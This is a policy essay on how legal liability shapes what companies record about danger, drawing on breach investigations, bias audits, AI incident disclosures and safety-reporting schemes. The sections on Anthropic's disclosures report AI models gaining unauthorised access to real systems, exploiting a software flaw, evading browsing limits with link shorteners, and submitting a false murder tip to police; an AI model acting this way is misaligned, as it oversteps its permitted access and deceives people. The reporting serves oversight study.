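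Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, report on 69 interviews they held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how hackers got in. Twenty-three of the interviewees were lawyers. The researchers reached 70 percent of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, but did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Because people were uneasy about being recorded, one researcher took notes instead, and the team sent all the participants a summary to check.

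### Breaches without a written report

All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One lawyer said plaintiffs will fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to tell them there isn't one. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups".

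Many of the lawyers said the Capital One and Rutter's rulings had made them doubt that they could keep a report privileged. One lawyer went from using written reports about 75 percent of the time before the Capital One ruling to less than 25 percent afterwards.

| What lawyers did | Legal reason | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Told investigators not to write a final report | A plaintiff cannot obtain a report that does not exist | Staff cannot check later what went wrong or whether they fixed it |
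| Kept recommendations out of writing | A plaintiff could point to advice the company ignored | Technical staff have less to show managers when they ask for money |
| Limited findings to a few decision-makers | Wide circulation weakens a claim of privilege | The people who know the systems best miss the discussion |
| Hired a new security firm after the breach | Its work looks more like help for the lawyers than ordinary business | The investigators lose time learning the network |

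When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped to draft it. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Some of this editing was defensible, since early theories about a breach often turn out to be wrong and one preliminary report had accused a company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance".

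Some lawyers worried more about investigators' recommendations than about their findings. If an investigator suggests nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of the next breach can ask about the other six. Many lawyers thought investigators could give their advice orally instead of in writing. The investigators replied that nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses, and that the employee who hears the advice may soon leave. They also said that lawyers who passed on technical advice often got it wrong.

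The breach reports that do exist are a misleading sample, because lawyers were more willing to commission one when hackers had got past good defences, and less willing when the company's security was terrible or a lawsuit was likely. As a result, companies tend to have the poorest records of the breaches they could learn the most from.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot show how common these practices are or prove what causes them. A practice described by half of 23 lawyers may not occur in half of all breaches, because some law firms handle thousands of incidents a year and others only a few. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020, but that figure doesn't show how many ended without a report. The interviewees also had commercial interests.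 Investigators sell their reports, and some interviewees suspected that specialist law firms exaggerated the importance of privilege to keep control of the work. The researchers did not measure whether companies without a report were more likely to be hacked again.

Published legal advice supports the lawyers' accounts. Milch (2021), in *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, quotes the law firm Debevoise, which suggested after the Clark Hill ruling that companies consider, among other things, having no investigative report at all. Milch, a former general counsel of Verizon, accepts that this may be good advice for winning a lawsuit but argues that it makes companies less secure.

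The interviews suggest that legal risk interferes less with security tests that companies run before anything has gone wrong, the closest equivalent to testing an AI model before release. Lawyers said they could rarely keep such tests from a plaintiff, but most interviewees thought the fear of creating evidence deterred companies more in theory than in practice, because preventing an attack was worth much more to the company. Legal risk did affect what companies got to read. One lawyer told investigators to leave an assessment as a draft because it was full of red warnings. Another said that particularly negative assessments never reached the client.

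This is fairly weak evidence against the theory that liability gives companies a reason to stay ignorant of risks. The interviewees mostly dealt with companies that had already decided to pay for a test, so they would seldom have met one that preferred not to know its weaknesses. A hacked company also loses its own data and business, which gives it a direct reason to look for weaknesses. An AI developer may have less to gain from finding a danger that mainly threatens other people.

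### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a record that plaintiffs could use against them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum, but federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so rejected women could use a posted ratio of 0.7 to support a lawsuit.

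For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does. Some employers may have used no such tool, or given managers enough say that the law did not cover it. The students may also have missed some audits. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. They also report that, according to auditors, some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private on their lawyers' advice.

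That advice makes sense if the city rarely checks. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts separately, so a year of violations could in theory cost an employer more than $500,000. But the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Employers therefore ran little risk of a fine if they stayed silent, but posting a bad ratio exposed them to the risk of a discrimination suit.

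The largest AI developers would find it harder to avoid disclosure this way under California's SB 53. The law's coverage depends mainly on computing power and revenue, so OpenAI could hardly publish nothing and leave people wondering whether it was exempt. It has much more freedom over how detailed its summaries are.

### What AI companies write down

Two antitrust cases against Google provide some of the best evidence on how a frontier developer handles sensitive messages. Google deleted employees' one-to-one chats after 24 hours by default, and it let employees decide whether to change that setting even when it had a duty to preserve evidence. In 2023, Judge James Donato let jurors in one case infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. In the other case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed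 no penalty because doing so would not have changed his conclusions about liability.

These cases concerned competition, and Google's AI safety researchers may keep better records than its sales staff. The rulings on Meta's lawyers concerned safety research, but that research was about social media. Together, the cases and rulings make it plausible that large AI companies sometimes discourage candid writing about danger, but they don't show that any of these companies has done so for a frontier model.

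Accounts by AI developers' staff mostly describe secrecy. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns. If that is right, the companies had recorded or at least discussed the risks, and a plaintiff might obtain the information through discovery.

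Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety research at OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that the company reprimanded him for sending board members a memo that warned about its weak security. OpenAI dismissed him some months after the reprimand but denied that raising these concerns was the reason.

Companies have also published policies meant to protect people who raise concerns. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Readers cannot tell from such a promise how many people use the channel or what happens to their reports.

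### Anthropic searches its own logs

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 provide more direct evidence of what records a developer keeps and how much of them anyone reads. On 30 July the company announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did in tests.

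That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious.

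Anthropic had therefore kept evidence of the January incident for about seven months without knowing it. The lawyers in the cybersecurity interviews could prevent a damaging report by telling an investigator not to write one. But an AI developer's systems create transcripts automatically, and a plaintiff can demand them whether or not anyone has read them. As with the automated flags on Adam Raine's messages, an unread transcript is better evidence of carelessness than of what managers knew. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have searched its transcripts sooner, because a model can now do most of the reading.

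### The false murder tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported some less serious behaviour by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, both because they asked it not to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

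The Philadelphia police then identified themselves. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on random web pages when it filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms that the police heard about it before Anthropic published its report. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

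The police learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. In a lawsuit, those 72 days would bear on whether Anthropic should have been watching more closely, and the last nine on how fast it acted once it knew. Nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline under SB 53, but the law almost certainly did not cover the incident.

Anthropic's explanation would also have been useful to a plaintiff. The company wrote that it had forbidden Claude to do several risky things, such as opening accounts or buying anything, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip harmed no one, but if detectives had arrested an innocent man because of it, his lawyer would have quoted that sentence to show that Anthropic had not taken an easy precaution.

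Anthropic drew criticism despite being open. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, is much harsher than the company's own account. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

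The police would probably never have learned where the tip came from if Anthropic had kept quiet, so the case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes reveal an embarrassing failure it could have hidden. It is weaker evidence of what the same company would do if its model had killed someone, because its lawyers would then expect a lawsuit immediately.

### The Federal Trade Commission asks for the records

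In mid-October, days after Anthropic's report, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer-protection law. The report cannot have caused the investigation, which had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The July disclosures might have contributed, but the reported dates are not enough to tell.

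The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

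Avoiding written records protects a company less against the commission than against a private plaintiff, because the commission can require the company to write reports and answer questions as well as hand over existing documents. It had already used similar powers in September 2025, when it ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. That earlier inquiry was a study of the industry, not an investigation of suspected violations.

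Consumer-protection law targets misleading reassurances, so a company can reduce its risk by publicly disclosing a danger that its records confirm, or by not offering the reassurance. Destroying records or not creating them would make deception harder to prove, but an employee could still testify about what the company knew.

### A prospectus has to mention the dangers

Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public gave it a legal reason to disclose risks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. If a registration statement misstates or omits an important fact, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it was careless. A lawyer who would delete a warning from an incident report may therefore insist on including it in a prospectus.

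Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 to risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the company had played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with its models' behaviour as routine.

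These warnings are too general to prove much about a particular injury. A test report on the fault that caused it would be far more useful to a plaintiff.

Anthropic also told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This warning is about the political consequences of the company's public views, which are a separate risk from a plaintiff using its safety reports in court.

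### Other reasons for silence and openness

Companies have reasons for secrecy unrelated to lawsuits. Trade secrets and security can explain why a developer redacts a published report, as Anthropic did when it left out the names of the organisations Claude had affected. They are weaker explanations for not writing an internal report, which a company can keep confidential. Cost can explain why a company skips a test, but not why its lawyers spend days arguing over how to describe a server. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity better explains missing or reworded internal records, because such records can come out in court or leak to a newspaper.

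Companies' fear of legal liability is hard to separate from their fear of bad publicity. Schwarcz and Wolff name both as reasons why companies kept cyberattacks quiet when no law required them to report them. The best evidence that legal risk has a separate effect is that lawyers said they changed their practice after the Capital One ruling. The ruling made it harder to keep reports privileged, while the bad publicity from being hacked was no worse than a year earlier. A count of reports before and after the ruling would be stronger evidence than lawyers' memories.

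Schwarcz and Wolff predict that greater liability will have similar effects on AI companies. Insurers might send in lawyers to shield information from plaintiffs, or require safeguards that look good in court without making the models safer. One important difference is that many of AI developers' staff and customers, unlike those of most hacked companies, care about safety research and expect to read the results.

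Anthropic's openness has several possible explanations too. It said it believes in being transparent about what its models do, and a reputation for transparency may make it easier to recruit researchers and sell to cautious businesses. It also had to decide what to tell the agencies whose websites Claude had used, and once it had told them, it could not count on them to keep quiet. The October report came 17 days before the share prospectus, when a company has good reason to disclose bad news, because investors cannot easily complain later about a problem that was public when they bought their shares.

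Disclosure can also attract lawsuits. ABC News reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had less choice about whether the incident became public, because Hugging Face already knew about it.

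## Legal changes that would reward finding and recording danger

In the earlier example of a $2 million test, a developer saved $2.2 million by staying ignorant if the test report would have counted against it in court. A legislature could keep such reports from plaintiffs, but staying ignorant would still save $200,000. It could also require the test, which would work if skipping it cost more than the developer saved by staying ignorant. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not be enough by itself. Or the legislature could make developers that failed to investigate pay extra when they lose in court. In the example, adding 37 percent to their compensation payments would make testing cheaper than skipping it.

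Aviation, medicine and environmental law all have long experience of protecting people who report danger.

| Programme | What it protects | From whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | The reporter's identity, and often the reporter from a fine or suspension | The aviation regulator | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | A hospital's confidential analysis of what went wrong | Plaintiffs, regulators and, with a narrow exception, prosecutors | Medical records and records that other laws require |
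| Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy (1995) | The company from part of its penalty | The agency itself, but not private plaintiffs | Serious harm, repeat violations and problems found by compulsory monitoring |

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

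The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme soon afterwards. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can report the mistake to NASA, whose staff remove the identifying details and return them to the pilot as a receipt. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake some other way, the pilot can usually avoid a fine or suspension by showing the receipt, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within 10 days.

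The scheme does not formally protect pilots from lawsuits, but they rarely need such protection, because the scheme does not cover accidents and NASA no longer knows who wrote each report. Reports that an airline collects from its own staff are more exposed. A federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for American Airlines' internal safety reports after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another federal judge refused to recognise one after a 2006 Comair crash in Kentucky.

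Many people evidently trust the scheme, since they have sent NASA about two million reports. Michal Tamuz, who studied the scheme in 1987, found that reporting increased after the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft that flew too close together. People who expect to be caught have more reason to report in return for leniency. It is harder to show that the reports made flying safer. Accident rates have fallen a great deal since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

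NASA's scheme would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Removing a pilot's name hides the source because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which one an anonymous incident report described. The experts who drafted Europe's rules for the most advanced models assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. NASA's scheme also protects individuals from punishment for their own mistakes, whereas the main worry in AI is that the company will be sued.

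### Privilege for hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally prevents plaintiffs from obtaining a hospital's analysis of its own errors or using it in court. The protection applies when the hospital sends the analysis to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies such reports from many hospitals. Plaintiffs can still get the patient's medical record, and the hospital cannot hide an existing document by sending a copy to the organisation.

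The federal act may not protect a report that another law also requires. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. A similar privilege for AI developers would therefore cover little of what SB 53 and the European code require them to write.

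Hospitals seem to value the system. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80 percent of those said its feedback had helped prevent future harm, though they were judging a service they had chosen to use. The inspector general's reviews of medical records found that 27 percent of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2008, just before the first of these organisations opened, and 25 percent in October 2018. Noel Eldridge and colleagues (2022) found much larger improvements between 2010 and 2019 among patients with heart attacks, pneumonia and some other conditions. Hospitals changed many practices in those years, so neither set of figures isolates the effect of the act.

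### Smaller fines for companies that confess

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, but it does not shield their audits from use as evidence. Under its audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If it found the violation by chance, it can still get a 75 percent reduction in that part. In both cases the EPA can recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Neighbours who were harmed can still sue and demand the audit.

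By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported their own violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared such cases with those the EPA had found itself and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies may have been reporting late paperwork and keeping quiet about worse problems, though careful companies may also have had few serious violations to report.

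For *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel combined the EPA's disclosure records with data on inspections and enforcement. They found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Sarah Stafford (2007) found a similar pattern in hazardous waste, where frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. She also found that facilities that disclosed a violation were less likely to be inspected afterwards. This is an extra reward for honesty, but a company could also disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away.

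In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short tested whether regulators were right to relax their scrutiny of companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves. They found that these companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Another of their studies, of industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, found that the commitments were more likely to produce real changes where regulators watched closely. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through.

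These studies are observational, so the companies that disclosed problems may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. But in all of them, leniency worked best where a regulator might have found the problem anyway. Regulators rarely inspect AI developers, so an offer of leniency would probably lead to fewer disclosures from them than it did from factories.

### What protection takes from victims

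Protecting a report can make an injured person's case impossible to prove. In 1996 Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a collision at a junction in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already applied for federal money to make the junction safer, and Guillen wanted its records of earlier accidents there. A federal law lets local governments withhold information they compile for such applications, so that they are not afraid to study dangerous roads.

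In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld that law but read it narrowly. A sheriff who had collected accident reports for ordinary police work would still have to hand them over, even if the county had used copies in its application. Similarly, plaintiffs in plane crash cases cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual findings.

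An AI law could follow this model by protecting a developer's analysis of an experiment while leaving the raw results available as evidence. The protection would make most sense for original research, which negligence law seldom requires. Extending it to established tests would sacrifice evidence to encourage work that the developer should be doing anyway.

Even this limited protection could hurt plaintiffs when the research is the proof. If a developer studied a million users and found that long conversations made some of them delusional, no individual chat log could replace that analysis. A plaintiff's expert could repeat it with the raw data, but only if the court ordered the developer to hand over private conversations from people outside the lawsuit.

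### Incident reports in California and Europe

SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public without making them privileged in court. The text published by AGORA allows officials to share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined information. If a plaintiff asked the state for a report, the state might claim official privilege, so it would be easier to demand the developer's copy.

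That copy may not contain much. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A bigger problem is that the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that never searches its logs has nothing to report, so this part of the law gives companies little reason to look.

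The European rules are more demanding. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easier for users to report them. At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether they have followed their own safety frameworks and record any failures and the reasons for them. That record would be very useful to a plaintiff.

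The code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which gives signatories some reassurance. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025) and repeated the principle with it. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this to the rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

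The code's preamble would not give a developer much protection in a damages suit. The code is voluntary, and its preamble does not make the report inadmissible or bind a court hearing a claim from someone who never signed the code. Under the new Product Liability Directive, the claimant need not prove wrongdoing, and the report's root-cause analysis could help with what the claimant does have to prove. Developers must report an incident even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved.

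European authorities must keep what they receive confidential, but that duty does not cover the developer's own copy. The Commission also states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

### Employees who report danger

SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of danger by keeping its own staff quiet. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the company punishes such an employee, the employee only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. A court can also order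 the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

The protection does not cover giving documents to a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer, and an engineer's concern about suicidal teenagers would usually fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen point to an older section of the Labor Code that protects all employees in California who report violations of any law to the authorities or to suitable colleagues. That section may not help someone who reports a dangerous but legal decision.

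SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that an officer accused of wrongdoing does not see the report about it. The sharing requirement could help a plaintiff seeking punitive damages, because it means that warnings sent through the channel must reach senior people. This gives directors a strong reason to act on the warnings, though a company might also try to discourage staff from using the channel.

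In Europe, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Kodama and Chen note that employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection since August 2026.

### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator can find dangers that a developer missed or preferred not to look for, and its records are outside the developer's control. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how much those assessors were involved, but it apparently allows them to report no involvement at all. The European code requires independent evaluators for new models, except those similar to models already shown to be safe. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release, and they may need a version of the model with minimal safeguards.

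A plaintiff can generally demand an evaluator's findings. A developer that has a copy must produce it in discovery unless a privilege applies. If the developer has no copy, the plaintiff can subpoena the evaluator, and a confidentiality agreement alone will not defeat the subpoena. A judge can still limit a request that is too burdensome or would expose trade secrets. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to let Microsoft obtain two professors' confidential interviews with employees of its rival Netscape, partly because disclosure would discourage such research. An evaluator could make a similar argument for withholding interviews with a developer's staff, but the argument would be weaker for tests of the model that injured the plaintiff.

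Even if the plaintiff obtains the report, the jury may not be allowed to rely on it. Unlike the developer's own records, an outsider's report is usually hearsay unless the developer authorised or adopted it. The plaintiff may still be able to use the report to show that the developer received a warning, or call the evaluator as a witness.

Evaluators may also hesitate to offend the companies they examine. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the main independent testing groups, and some probably still own shares in those developers. The groups also depend on the developers for access to unreleased models. The European code excludes evaluators who depend financially on the developer, but its definition leaves unclear whether a staff member's old shares would count. A legal right of access would protect evaluators' independence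 better, because a developer could not shut out a group that had published something embarrassing.

### Reporting instead of liability?

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that legislators should concentrate on compulsory reporting, audits and tests, and expect less from liability. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met experts to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market, hoping that insurers would learn which safeguards worked and reward companies for using them. The market grew, but insurers never collected good enough data, and a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Congress did not pass a general reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022.

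Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from this history that California was right to emphasise transparency in SB 53, since reports can give regulators and insurers data that voluntary disclosure does not provide. They describe the act as limiting penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people. That could mislead readers, because the limit applies to penalties for violating the act, not to what victims can recover in tort.

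Sharkey and Abraham are more optimistic about insurance. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and point out that cyber insurance has become a $16.5 billion business in the United States. But insurers in a large market can pay claims without making anyone safer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a way to verify what companies say about their safeguards. This lack of verification supports Schwarcz and Wolff's call for compulsory audits.

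Liability may still be needed to make companies care about what the audits find. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that insurance will probably not work without liability, because companies would not bear the costs of the harm they cause. Reporting tends to increase liability. After California's 2002 law required companies to tell people about stolen data, many of those people sued. By 2015, according to a survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, a breach cost a company an average of about $1.07 million in legal expenses and $170,000 in notifications. A legislature that requires reporting instead of passing new liability rules will therefore still create some additional liability.

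### When required tests become formalities

Compulsory testing greatly helps victims because it creates evidence instead of hiding it. But companies may produce the documents without looking hard for problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formally correct procedures. They recommend that developers document how they weigh risks and why, so that an outsider can see whether anyone engaged with the problem.

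They also hold up aviation software as a model because its developers must trace each requirement through design and testing and submit to outside checks. But its record is mixed. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed their noses down, and the crashes killed 346 people. The software largely did what its designers had specified. However, they had let it act on a single faulty sensor and had misjudged how pilots would respond, and thorough documents could not make up for these bad assumptions about the danger.

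The European code sets a quality standard to discourage empty testing. Evaluations should be reproducible, resemble real conditions closely enough to be informative, and avoid errors such as testing a model on questions from its training data. SB 53 has no comparable standard. Even detailed European rules depend on officials who can recognise a weak test, and the code's drafters thought the unit responsible for AI safety should grow to 100 people.

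Companies can also ignore a duty to report. Since 1977, American chemical companies have had to tell the EPA about evidence that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered to cap penalties for companies that handed over studies they should have reported earlier, and it received more than 10,000 studies and reports. Many companies had evidently been withholding evidence of danger for years. The cap limited what they would pay for admitting this, so the duty and the cap together brought out evidence that the duty alone had not. But the duty covered only evidence that companies already had, so a company could still comply without studying whether its chemicals were dangerous.

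### Extra damages for failing to look

Ramakrishnan suggests four ways for legislatures to make ignorance of danger more expensive. A developer that loses a tort case could owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or at least taken reasonable steps to do so. It could also owe extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent investigators to look periodically for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and senior officers could be personally liable if the company had not employed such investigators. The company, its directors and its officers could also face penalties if the company had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the disaster.

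These proposals would not take evidence away from victims, and the money would give more of them a reason to sue. The last one would also make causation easier to prove, because a plaintiff who had proved that the developer tortiously caused the catastrophe would need only a plausible case that the missing precaution would have prevented it. Personal liability could influence managers even when the company is too small to pay for a disaster, since directors could lose their own houses and savings. It would have less influence if the company could insure its directors or promise to cover their losses, so a legislature would have to restrict both.

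The investigator requirement could easily become a formality. A developer could hire a friendly firm, limit what the firm examined and keep the certificate to use in its defence. Ramakrishnan requires the investigators to be competent and credibly independent, but a court would assess their competence and independence only after people had been hurt.

A more serious weakness is that plaintiffs can collect extra damages for a developer's failure to investigate only if they win the underlying case. If victims can't prove that a model harmed them because its developer never studied the harm, the developer pays neither the compensation nor the penalty. The proposals would therefore help least with slow psychological harms that only the developer could have studied. A regulator that could fine developers for skipping such studies would not have to wait for an injury or prove who caused it.

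Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully offset the incentives that liability creates, especially for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better basis for governing AI. He now wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate, with officials or independent firms given the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. He changed his mind because dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge while understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage. That combination also makes the duty hard to write, because it is much easier for a legislature to specify a test for a known danger than a search for an unknown one.
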